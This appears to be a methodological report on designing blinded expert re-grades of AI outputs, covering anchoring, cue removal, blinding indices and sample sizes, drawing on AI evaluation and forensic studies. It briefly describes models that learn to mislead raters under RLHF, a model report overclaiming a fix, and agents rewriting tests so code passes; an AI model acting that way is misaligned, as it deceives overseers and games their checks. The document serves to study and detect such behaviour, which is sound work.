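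Blinding the raters does not address the training code faults described in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, because those faults affect why the models became misleading rather than how people judged them. The critics also acknowledge in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF* that their own evidence is "not comprehensive".

Later studies of the same problem used different measurements. *Machine Bullshit* compares the share of answers that got the evaluator's top mark with the frequency of misleading language. This comparison does not show what share of wrong answers raters approve. Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026), in *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, measured changes of opinion. They randomly assigned 835 people to read texts on ten political issues. The texts were either neutral or written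 by one of four models.

A model that had learned to imitate persuasive arguments changed opinions by 0.30 standard deviations more than its predecessor. Further training on pairs of more and less persuasive arguments, a method related to RLHF, added only 0.03, which could easily be chance. This is some evidence against the claim that training on preferences always makes a model more persuasive, but the model had already learned from the same collection of arguments and may have had little left to gain. Nobody could count the wrong answers people had approved, because questions such as whether to keep the penny in circulation have no correct answer.

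### Researchers as the experts

Hosking and colleagues tested whether an assertive tone hides errors. They instructed several models to write news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides in either a cautious or an assertive style. Crowdworkers marked the errors without seeing these instructions. The instructions might also have changed how many errors the models made, so the three researchers marked a sample of outputs themselves for comparison.

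| Style of the output | Factual errors reported by crowdworkers | Factual errors reported by the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% of outputs | 12.5% of outputs |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

By this measure, the crowdworkers missed most of the errors, and the gap was widest for assertive outputs. However, the researchers knew what they expected to find and could easily recognise assertive text. They acknowledge that their ratings are not strictly unbiased.

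A few biased judgements could have changed the size of the result. The percentages correspond to errors in 14 of 57 assertive outputs and 6 of 48 cautious ones. If the researchers had been too strict with four of the assertive outputs, the correct figure would be 10 of 57, or 17.5%. The gap between researchers and crowdworkers would then be 15 points instead of 22, about the same as for outputs with no style instruction. It would still be much wider than the 5 points for cautious outputs, so it is more certain that assertive and cautious outputs differ than by how much.

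The same study shows that telling graders what to look for can affect their overall verdict. One group rated only the general quality of each output, while another checked it for a list of errors before rating its quality. For almost every kind of error, the second group's quality ratings followed the reported errors more closely. These graders may have judged better by looking harder, or may have wanted their ratings to match the errors they had just reported. Either way, a re-grader who is told that a study is about fabricated evidence may give a different overall verdict from one who is not.

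METR's *Research Update* also used its own researchers as the experts. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an AI model from early 2025, attempted 18 real tasks from two open-source software projects, and 38% of its attempts passed the tests that the original human programmers had written. The researchers reviewed 15 attempts by hand, 4 of which had passed the tests, and concluded that none was good enough to merge (add to the project) without further work.

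These reviewers knew that an AI had written every patch (a proposed change to the code), and they compared each one with the human solution. They also knew the test results, because they checked whether any patches had passed by cheating. They found the core function missing or incorrect in all 11 patches that had failed the tests and in 1 of the 4 that had passed. The reviewers may have found the same faults as the tests independently, or they may have based their judgments on the test results. In one published example, they explain a fault by citing two failed tests.

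The reviewers' verdicts on core functions are therefore not an independent check of the tests, but their verdicts on matters the tests did not cover are more informative. The reviewers found formatting or similar problems in 73% of the patches that failed the tests and 75% of those that passed, so passing did not seem to go with tidier code.

### Maintainers who were not told the source

For the March 2026 study, METR recruited four maintainers (the programmers who decide which changes a project accepts) from three open-source projects. They reviewed 296 patches by five AI models and 47 by people, without knowing which were which. The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that grades code automatically by running tests. The newest model was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, so the results do not describe current systems.

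The projects had already accepted all 47 human patches, yet the maintainers accepted only 68% of them in the study. METR attributes part of this gap to the subjectivity of the final decision, since the maintainers thought the human patches were on average about 90% of the way to being acceptable. The maintainers also worked without some of the automatic checks they normally use. Without the human patches for comparison, the researchers might have attributed all the rejections caused by this strictness to failings of the AI models.

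To allow for it, METR divided the AI models' acceptance rates by 0.68. The adjusted rates were on average 24 percentage points below the models' scores from the automatic grader, compared with 35 points without the adjustment. These two gaps imply that the maintainers accepted about 39% of the AI patches that had passed the tests.

The gap is real, but its size is uncertain. The 68% baseline comes from only 47 human patches, so its 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 55% to 81%, and METR did not include this uncertainty in its results. The gap would be about 16 points with a baseline of 55% and about 30 points with a baseline of 81%.

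The calculation also counts every patch that failed the tests as one the maintainers would have rejected. In a small check of 31 such patches, covering 27 tasks, the tests had rejected a valid patch for only one task.

The main cue the maintainers could still see was the first-round label. To make up for the missing checks, METR told them that the patches had passed an automatic grader. The message was the same for every patch, so it did not obviously favor any model, but it may have made the maintainers more willing to accept patches in general.

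Dividing by the human acceptance rate does not remove this effect, because the AI patches had more potential rejections for the message to prevent. If the message led maintainers to drop 15% of the rejections they would otherwise have made, regardless of who wrote the patch, the gap without the message would have been about 31 points instead of 24.

The maintainers may also have recognised some of the patches. METR does not claim that they could not tell whether a person or an AI wrote a patch, since AI-written code has characteristic patterns and mistakes. They knew that some patches were by people, and those patches were already part of projects they maintained. A maintainer who remembered one would have known that the project had accepted it. This would make the human acceptance rate too high and the AI models' adjusted rates too low, which would exaggerate the gap, whereas the message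 about the tests would reduce it.

### Seeing the same task several times

Each task could come up several times because different models had attempted it, and a maintainer who had spotted a trap in one patch might look for it in the next. METR therefore sent out the patches in waves, with no more than one attempt at each task per wave. It then tested whether the acceptance rate changed from wave to wave, controlling for model and task. The rate rose by 1.6 percentage points per wave, which could easily be chance (p = 0.67).

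This test makes a very large effect unlikely but does not rule out a moderate one. The 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of about 6 points per wave to a rise of about 9. If the change were the same in each wave, the interval for the difference between the first attempt a maintainer saw and the fifth would run from a fall of 23 points to a rise of 35. The test also measures only a steady trend, so effects could cancel out if earlier patches made maintainers stricter on some tasks and more lenient on others.

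### Why METR's two studies do not measure the effect of blinding

The researchers in 2025 accepted none of the 4 patches that had passed the tests, while the maintainers in 2026 accepted about 39% of such patches. Knowing that an AI wrote the code may have made the 2025 reviewers harsher, but blinding was only one of five changes that METR lists. The others were the use of project maintainers as reviewers, a different source of tasks, a larger sample that covered five models instead of one, and a baseline of human patches.

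The tasks also differed greatly in size. Human solutions changed more than 500 lines of code on average in the first study and about 17 in the second, so METR warns that the results are not strictly comparable.

A change in the rules could explain the difference by itself. In 2025, patches without adequate tests of their own failed, and all four patches that had passed the automatic grader failed for this reason. In 2026, METR asked the maintainers to ignore missing tests. Even a blinded reviewer would have rejected all four patches under the 2025 rule. To measure the effect of knowing the source, researchers would have to keep the patches, reviewers and rules the same and vary only the label, as the code-review experiment at Microsoft did.

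### Removing the name but not the style

Patwardhan and colleagues, at OpenAI, also tried to hide the source. They gave professionals a task from their own occupation and asked them to rank two or more unlabelled pieces of work, such as reports or spreadsheets. Each comparison took more than an hour on average. The researchers removed model names from the filenames but did not change the content or style, because the professionals were grading those too.

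The professionals may have recognised some of the models. Patwardhan and colleagues note that OpenAI's models often used em dashes, that Claude often wrote in the first person, and that Grok sometimes called itself Grok. The best model at the time, Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the human expert in 47.6% of comparisons. That figure could be too low if recognising AI work led the professionals to mark it down, or too high if it led them to favour it.

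Their verdicts were also quite open to influence. Two professionals grading the same work reached an agreement score of 71%, counting cases where one called a tie and the other picked a winner as half agreement.

*Joules-to-GDP* (2026) uses the same tasks but has an AI model as the judge and hides more from it. Software first extracts a cleaned-up version of each piece of work, and the researchers balance the order in which the two pieces appear. The judge can still see the layout because it is shown images of the work. Its verdict matched the human experts' in 23 of 32 comparisons. Thirty-two comparisons are too few to tell whether the extra cleaning made the grading fairer, and the experts may have recognised the source themselves, so agreement with them would not show that it did.

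### A second engineer who saw the machines' verdicts

The benchmark by Heiner and colleagues at the data company Surge AI covers a kind of failure that can mislead a hurried rater. In one task, the user asked for trustworthy fraud labels in a dataset. Claude Opus 5.5 began its report with "I've fixed the fraud labeling" while known problems remained. A person who read only the report might have approved the work.

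An AI grader judges each attempt against a list of specific criteria. It is not told which criteria are serious enough to fail the whole attempt, so it cannot adjust a verdict to reach a particular outcome. To test whether AI graders could do this job, Heiner and colleagues compared three of them with software engineers. For five tasks, a second engineer repeated the first engineer's work without seeing the labels.

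| Compared with the first engineer | Same verdict on a criterion (293 verdicts) | Same preferred attempt (15 pairs) |
|---|---|---|
| Second engineer | 85% | 14 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 85% | 14 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 86% | 13 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 86% | 9 |

The AI graders appear to agree with an engineer about as often as another engineer does. But when the three AI graders were unanimous, both engineers saw their verdict before confirming or overturning it, although the second engineer did not see the first's labels. An engineer who knew the procedure could also tell that all three graders had agreed, which implied confidence in the verdict.

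If the engineers were swayed, their agreement with the AI graders is too high. The effect on the comparison with the second engineer is less obvious. Suppose the AI graders are unanimous on 100 criteria, and each engineer would object to 10 of their verdicts if working blind. Suppose seeing the verdicts makes each engineer drop half of those objections at random.

| If the engineers would object to | Engineers disagree with each other: blind | Shown the verdicts | Each engineer disagrees with the AI graders: blind | Shown the verdicts |
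|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different criteria | 20 | 10 | 10 | 5 |
| The same criteria | 0 | 5 | 10 | 5 |

If the engineers object to different criteria because of slips or personal standards, showing them the verdicts halves both their disagreement with each other and their disagreement with the AI graders. If all three AI graders had made the same real mistakes, the engineers would object to the same criteria. Two blinded engineers would then agree with each other completely and expose 10 mistakes. If they saw the verdicts instead, they would disagree with each other as often as with the AI graders, so the graders would look as good as a second engineer.

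The reported 85–86% is consistent with that second case, but also with the AI graders being as reliable as engineers. Heiner and colleagues do not report how many of the 293 verdicts were unanimous or how often the engineers overturned one. Even with those counts, one would need a blinded sample to tell how many objections the engineers had dropped. The 95% confidence intervals are also wide, at 78% to 92% for the second engineer and much the same for the AI graders.

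The engineers also chose the better of two attempts, which provides a partial check because the unanimous verdicts they saw concerned individual criteria. GPT-6 Astra matched the first engineer on 86% of criteria but on only 9 of the 15 choices (60%). This drop could mean that the visible verdicts had inflated its agreement on the criteria. But the other two AI graders showed no such drop, and with 15 pairs the confidence interval for GPT-6 Astra's agreement on the choices runs from 32% to 84%.

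Any bias in the engineers' labels could also have affected the choice of grader. The benchmark now uses a different model, GPT-6 Sol, which Heiner and colleagues selected after an internal comparison that included these labels. If the engineers had leaned towards the verdicts that the three AI graders shared, the comparison would have favoured a model that makes the same mistakes as those graders. *Tampered ML* avoided part of this problem by recording each validator's choice before revealing the official answer.

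## How should a blinded re-grade be set up and checked?

Forensic scientists already use a procedure much like a blinded re-grade, called sequential unmasking. A fingerprint examiner documents a smudged print from a crime scene before looking at the suspect's clear print, because the clear print can sway how the examiner reads the smudged one. *Context Management Toolbox* (Dror, Thompson and colleagues, 2015) proposed a stricter version, in which examiners also record how confident they are in their first analysis and face limits on changing it later. In a re-grade, the AI output corresponds to the smudged print, and the earlier verdict, model confidence and model identity correspond to the suspect's print.

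After the Madrid train bombing, FBI examiners wrongly declared with "100 percent certainty" that a fingerprint belonged to Brandon Mayfield, an American lawyer. CSAFE's *A Practical Tool for Information Management in Forensic Decisions* (2025) suggests that Mayfield's religion and place on an FBI watch list may have biased them. According to *Biased and Biasing*, the FBI laboratory later put more emphasis on working from the evidence to the suspect, partly because an official inquiry had criticised the examiners' circular reasoning.

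### Listing and removing the cues

The researcher first lists all the information that could reach the expert besides the task and the output. CSAFE describes a worksheet for this. The user names each piece of information and its source, and rates the information from 1 to 5 on its power to bias, its objectivity (whether different experts would read it the same way) and its relevance to the task. The user then writes down how to limit any harm.

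In a re-grade, the expert should see the passage that a question refers to, because it is essential, but not the first-round label, which is strongly biasing and has little relevance. A rater's comment that a quotation is made up is both biasing and relevant, so the expert should see it later. This sorting fails if it leaves out a cue that nobody noticed. To check for such cues, a colleague who did not prepare the files can open a few of them on the experts' screen and write down everything they can infer.

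A filename such as "approved_017", a folder's order or a file's date can reveal the label even after names and scores are removed from the page. METR deleted stray debugging files from its AI-written patches to avoid penalising the models for them, but such files can also reveal that an AI system wrote the code. Each output should get a random number, and the staff who deal with the experts should not have the key that links these numbers to labels and systems.

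Transcripts of AI agents, which record every step a system took, are harder to clean. The system's name may appear in its own messages or in its instructions. Replacing every name with "the assistant" helps, but the format of its commands may still identify it. For some tasks, the expert can judge the final result without the transcript. But when the fault is in the process, for example when an agent has rewritten a test so that its code will pass, the expert needs the transcript and the researcher has to accept weaker blinding.

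The instructions can also be a cue. Asking experts to "find the errors that raters missed" reveals the hypothesis, and "check whether these answers are correct" is enough. Experts should use the first raters' standard for a correct answer, because applying new rules will overturn labels that were right under the old ones.

Staff at the language-learning company Duolingo relabelled short texts by who might plausibly say them, such as a child or a vegetarian, under new guidelines. Gao, Monroe and colleagues (2026) report in *WhoSaidIt* that these guidelines no longer let annotators assume a speaker's gender from that of their partner. For the label "female", kappa between old and new labels was 1.00 in Japanese and 0.04 in English. The researchers chose many of the texts because a model disagreed with their old labels, so agreement across the whole collection was probably higher. Treating the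 English figure as the annotators' error rate would wrongly blame them for the change in guidelines.

### Rewriting outputs into one style

Even without a name, an output's style may reveal its source. Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024), in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, tried to prevent this when they compared ideas from a language model with ideas from 49 researchers in the same field. The model and the researchers used the same template and covered the same topics. A language model then edited all the ideas into one style, under instructions to change only wording and formatting. One member of the team checked that every human idea had kept its content. In a small test, experts who tried to tell the AI's ideas from the human ones were right 50% of the time, the same as guessing.

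Rewriting hides tone, layout and favourite phrases, but not content, which can also be distinctive. Rewriting suited this study because reviewers were judging the ideas, not the prose. In a study of feedback exploitation, the prose may have misled the raters, so an editor that tones down a confident claim removes the feature under study.

One way around this is to have raters judge the original answer, because the study is about what persuades them, and experts judge a rewritten one, because their job is to establish whether it is correct. Removing the persuasive wording might even make the experts more accurate. But an edit can also fix a mistake. If the original answer overstates a finding and the edited one adds "in some cases", the expert will approve a claim that the rater never saw. Someone who is not grading should therefore compare each pair of versions, and experts should also judge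 a random sample of the originals to show whether rewriting changes the verdicts. It is probably safer not to rewrite computer programs at all, because tangled structure can itself hide a fault.

### Choosing and ordering the outputs

The sample should contain both approved and rejected outputs. If experts receive only approvals, they may work out the label from the selection alone. The false positive rate also can't be calculated from approvals alone, because it depends on how many wrong outputs the raters rejected.

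Researchers often sample equal numbers of approved and rejected outputs, and must then weight the results. Suppose raters approved 700 outputs and rejected 300, and experts re-grade 100 of each. The experts judge 20 of the approved outputs and 90 of the rejected ones to be wrong. Without weighting, the false positive rate (the share of wrong outputs that raters approved) is 20 out of 110, or 18%. But the samples represent 140 wrong outputs among the 700 approved and 270 among the 300 rejected, so the correct estimate is 140 out of 410, or 34%.

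Some of the outputs should be of known quality, such as answers to questions with a reliable answer key. These show how often the experts are wrong and whether they are too strict. METR checked for strictness by including patches that the projects had already accepted. The known-quality outputs are useful only if they resemble the rest, because experts who catch a crude planted error may still miss subtle ones, and may start looking for traps.

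Each expert should get the outputs in a different random order, so that tiredness and changing standards do not affect one system more than another. Two answers to the same question should go to different experts, or at least be graded in separate sessions, as with METR's waves of patches.

### Locking the first verdict

The expert records a verdict, a confidence level and a written reason that points to the fault, and the software then locks all three. Without the lock, experts could change their verdicts unnoticed after seeing a cue. The reason helps the researcher tell a firm objection from a vague doubt.

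In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) tested whether recording a verdict before seeing an AI's opinion makes a difference. Nineteen veterinary radiologists examined 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings. Eleven saw the AI's opinion straight away, and eight saw it only after recording their own. When the AI reported a finding, 71% of verdicts in the first group agreed with it, compared with 65% in the second. With so few radiologists, that difference could be chance (p = 0.07), but it is in the direction expected from anchoring.

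The eight who had already committed to their verdicts revised only 70 of 10,560, and deferred to the tool in about 5% of the cases where they disagreed with it. Some of this was stubbornness, because the tool was more accurate than they were. Revisions made after a verdict is locked can therefore understate how much a cue usually influences graders.

Locking did not seem to take longer. Both groups averaged about 190 seconds per X-ray, but the estimates are uncertain enough that the true difference could be more than a minute.

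### Testing whether the blinding held

Once all the verdicts are in, the experts look at a sample of outputs again and guess which system produced each one. Asking earlier would encourage them to look for clues while they are grading. The statistician Heejung Bang proposed an index for such guesses in 2004:

index = (right guesses − wrong guesses) / all answers, including "don't know"

The blinding index is calculated separately for each source. It equals 1 if every guess is right, −1 if every guess is wrong and 0 if right and wrong guesses balance. For example, if experts see 60 outputs from a model before training and 60 from after it, each set of 60 has its own index.

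| Actual source | Guessed "trained" | Guessed "earlier" | "Don't know" | Bang's index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained model | 30 | 12 | 18 | (30 − 12) / 60 = 0.30 |
| Earlier model | 18 | 24 | 18 | (24 − 18) / 60 = 0.10 |

Muñoz Laguna, Kolahi and Bang (2025), in *Unmasking three blinding indices for randomized controlled trials*, give 0.2 as a strict limit for successful blinding and 0.3 as a looser one, and describe both as ad hoc. The trained model's index of 0.30 meets neither limit, but with 60 outputs its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.10 to 0.50, so the blinding could be mostly intact or badly broken. The paper's real example is a trial in which cardiologists judged initial readings by either an AI system or a human sonographer. The index was 0.07 for the AI's readings and 0.09 for the sonographers', based on nearly 3,500 answers.

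The two figures need to be read together. In an acupuncture trial that the same tutorial covers, all 42 patients who had real acupuncture guessed that it was real, and so did 19 of the 21 who had a sham version. Bang's index is 1.00 for the first group and −0.81 for the second, although both groups gave nearly the same answers. Experts who suspect that every output comes from the misleading model would produce a similar pattern. *A simple blinding index for randomized controlled trials* (Petroff, Bacak and colleagues, 2024) avoids this problem by subtracting the sham group's share of "real" guesses from the real-acupuncture group's share, which gives 0.10. In the example above, splitting the "don't know" answers equally gives 39/60 − 27/60, or 0.20.

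"Don't know" answers are hard to interpret. In a trial of a heart procedure, Petroff and colleagues found that 29% of patients gave this answer at one hospital and 72% at another, probably because staff put the question differently. *A New Framework for Interpreting the Outcomes* notes the argument that some people answer "don't know" to appear balanced. These answers pull Bang's index towards 0, so a cautious panel can make poor blinding look good. Petroff and colleagues would make everyone guess, but people who dislike guessing may then leave the question blank.

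### When a right guess comes from quality

Experts can identify a source without any leak because one system is better. Suppose 80% of the trained model's outputs are correct and 60% of the earlier model's are. An expert who judges correctness perfectly and assumes that training helps, with no other clue to the source, guesses "trained" for every correct output and "earlier" for every wrong one. Bang's index is then 0.60 for the trained model and −0.20 for the earlier one, and Petroff's index is 0.20, the same as in the first example.

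In medicine, researchers try to avoid this by asking patients to guess before the treatment has had time to work. A re-grader judges the output within minutes, so there may be no such interval. A better test uses outputs of known quality. The expert in this example guesses "trained" for every correct output, whichever model wrote it, so Petroff's index falls to 0 when calculated on the correct outputs alone. If the index stays well above 0 among outputs of equal quality, experts are probably recognising something else, such as style. It also helps to ask experts why they made each guess, because "it uses the same headings every time" suggests a different problem from "it was right".

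A high index shows only that bias was possible. To test whether it occurred, the researcher can use the method of the label-swapping studies, giving a new group of experts the outputs with false model names on a random half and checking whether the grades change with the names.

### Revealing the cues

The reveal should wait until the experts have finished all their blind verdicts and guesses. Ebadian and colleagues showed the official answer after each pair of designs, so their validators could learn what kind of flaw to expect in the next pair. An expert who sees a system's name after each output could likewise learn to recognise that system's style. The drawback of waiting is that experts must reread outputs they have half forgotten.

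Re-graders should see cues one at a time and have a chance to revise their grade after each, because otherwise nobody can tell which cue caused a change. *Biased and Biasing* recommends starting with information that is relevant, objective and not very biasing. In a re-grade, they might see reference material first, then the confidence figure, the label, the rater's comments and the system's name.

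The X-ray experiment shows why it helps to separate a verdict from a confidence figure. The AI tool gave each finding a percentage and flagged those at 60% or above. Radiologists who saw the percentages and flags from the start reported 20% of the findings scored 55 to 59% and 48% of those scored 60 to 65%. Radiologists who made their own judgments first reported 25% and 40%. A few points of confidence would hardly justify the larger jump in the first group, so the flag probably had more influence than the percentage.

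Locking a grader's first verdict before showing them more information preserves that verdict, but the information can still sway their next one. Dror, Wolf and colleagues (2022), in *Contextual information in medicolegal death investigation decision-making*, asked 252 people, mostly from a professional organisation of medical examiners, whether four people, each killed by a single gunshot, had died by suicide or homicide. Everyone saw the same autopsy photographs, with a story and scene photographs that suggested one or the other. In one case, some participants judged the autopsy photographs before getting the suicide story. At first, 20 of them answered homicide and none answered suicide. After the story, 2 answered homicide and 19 answered suicide.

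Across all four cases, people who got the suicide story ended with 153 verdicts of suicide and 25 of homicide, while those who got the homicide story ended with 10 of suicide and 181 of homicide. Recording an autopsy verdict first did not reduce the story's influence. Much of that influence may have been reasonable, since a wound alone often cannot settle who fired the gun. The radiologists, who rarely revised their verdicts, saw only one more opinion about the same image. For both groups, the raters' error rate should be based on their blind verdicts.

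Later verdicts can still correct real oversights, and Dror and colleagues suggest several limits on changes in the fingerprint version. A laboratory could cap the number of changes, let examiners add to their first analysis but not delete from it, or require a blind review by another examiner before anyone changes a confident conclusion. The last rule transfers most easily to a re-grade, where a second blinded expert could judge any output on which the first had abandoned a confident verdict. Recording a change makes possible bias visible but does not remove it.

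Gao and colleagues followed a similar order at Duolingo. Annotators labelled each text before seeing a model's answer. A senior expert then checked a random sample and some of the texts on which annotator and model disagreed. The expert kept the annotator's label unless there was clear evidence against it, which limited the model's influence. But because the labels were yes or no, correcting a disagreement always meant switching to the model's answer, and mistakes that annotator and model shared could be found only in the random sample. Reviewing equal numbers of agreements and disagreements would show how common these shared mistakes were. Each language also had only one main annotator, so the researchers could not measure how often two people working independently would agree.

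### Measuring anchoring inside the study

To measure how much the label would have mattered, which a blinded re-grade alone cannot show, the researcher can add a final session of new outputs and show the label on a random half of them. The adoption rate can then be calculated from the overturn rates with and without the label. This session should come after the main blind grading, because experts who see that raters approved most outputs may start to assume that raters also approved the outputs whose labels are hidden.

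The difficulty is the number of outputs. Suppose blinded experts would overturn 39% of labels and unblinded experts 33%, as English mammogram readers did with recalls. The number needed in each arm is

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two overturn rates. The 1.96 sets the 5% significance level, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size. With 0.39 and 0.33, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.459 / 0.0036, or about 1,000 outputs per arm.

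| Overturn rate, label hidden | Overturn rate, label shown | Adoption rate | Outputs per arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 39% | 33% | 0.15 | 1,000 |
| 39% | 29% | 0.26 | 350 |
| 39% | 20% | 0.49 | 90 |
| 20% | 17% | 0.15 | 2,600 |
| 20% | 15% | 0.25 | 900 |
| 20% | 10% | 0.50 | 200 |

At half an hour per output, the first row would take 1,000 hours of expert time, more than most panels can give. These numbers cover only one kind of label and one model, so a researcher who wants separate adoption rates for approvals and rejections, before and after training, needs four such comparisons. The formula also assumes independent verdicts, so the study must be larger if some experts follow labels much more readily than others.

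A smaller study can still rule out large effects. With 150 outputs per arm and overturn rates of 39% and 33%, the 95% confidence interval for the change would run from a 5-point rise to a 17-point fall. That is too wide to show whether the label had any influence, but it would exclude a 30-point fall like the one among firearms examiners.

### Getting more from fewer outputs

Re-grading only outputs where the expert has already disagreed with the label, as the skin-biopsy trial did, can save effort. Suppose experts blindly grade 500 approved outputs and reject 195 (39%). Months later they grade these 195 again, with the label visible on a random half. If 10% of verdicts change when the label is hidden and 25% change when it is visible, about 97 outputs in each half are enough to detect the difference.

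The adoption rate in this example is 1 − 75 / 90, or 0.17. The study needs about 700 gradings, whereas comparing separate sets of outputs would need about 1,700 to detect the same rate. The long gap gives experts time to forget, but they may remember a striking argument more easily than a slide of skin cells, and an expert who remembers rejecting an argument will probably reject it again.

A test with planted false labels needs even fewer outputs and measures anchoring more directly. The researcher takes outputs known to be wrong, marks a random half "approved" and leaves the rest unmarked. Because the label is false, any extra approvals under it reflect anchoring rather than learning. If experts miss 20% of the errors without the label and 40% with it, about 80 verdicts per arm will usually reveal the difference. Ten experts could provide all 160 verdicts by grading 16 planted outputs each.

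Showing experts false labels deceives them, so the plan needs ethical review. Afterwards, the researcher has to tell the experts which labels were false and why, and let them withdraw their data. The false labels must also stay out of any dataset that others will use. Too many false labels could defeat the purpose, because experts who notice several absurd approvals may stop trusting any of the labels, much as the fingerprint specialists may have become suspicious of the famous expert's worksheet.

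### What it costs

Blinding removes context that experts may need. *Decision-making at the crime scene* notes that it is unclear how investigators could apply sequential unmasking at a real crime scene, where they would have to begin without being told what had happened. Some AI outputs pose the same difficulty. An expert cannot judge a reply in the middle of a long conversation without reading the earlier turns, which may name the system or show the user praising it. The researcher can remove the name and the praise but should keep the user's request.

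Grading 200 outputs at half an hour each takes 100 hours. The extra steps add 65 hours, for a total of 165: 20 to grade 40 added outputs of known quality, 25 for a second expert to grade 50 of the outputs, and 20 to spend five minutes on the reveals for each of the 240. A team without enough time should drop the reveals first, because they mostly help to explain the main result. Hiding the label protects that result and takes only a few minutes of file preparation.

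### What to disclose

Readers can judge a re-grade only if they know what the experts saw. Muñoz Laguna and colleagues note that published trials often lack the counts needed to calculate a blinding index, and that their researchers often cannot supply them on request. A published re-grade should therefore include:

- each cue, whether the experts could see it, and at what stage
- the experts' instructions, including what they knew about the study's purpose and whether their pay depended on their verdicts
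- how the researchers chose the outputs, with the numbers of approvals and rejections and any weights
- any rewriting or removal of text, and who checked that the meaning had survived
- the blind verdicts, set against the first-round labels separately for each model
- every later revision, with the cue that preceded it and the expert's original confidence
- results on outputs of known quality, and agreement between experts who graded the same output blind
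- the full table of guesses about the source, including "don't know" answers, and when the experts made them
- the adoption rate with its confidence interval, or a statement that nobody measured it
- any outputs the experts recognised, any blinding failures, and what the researchers did about them
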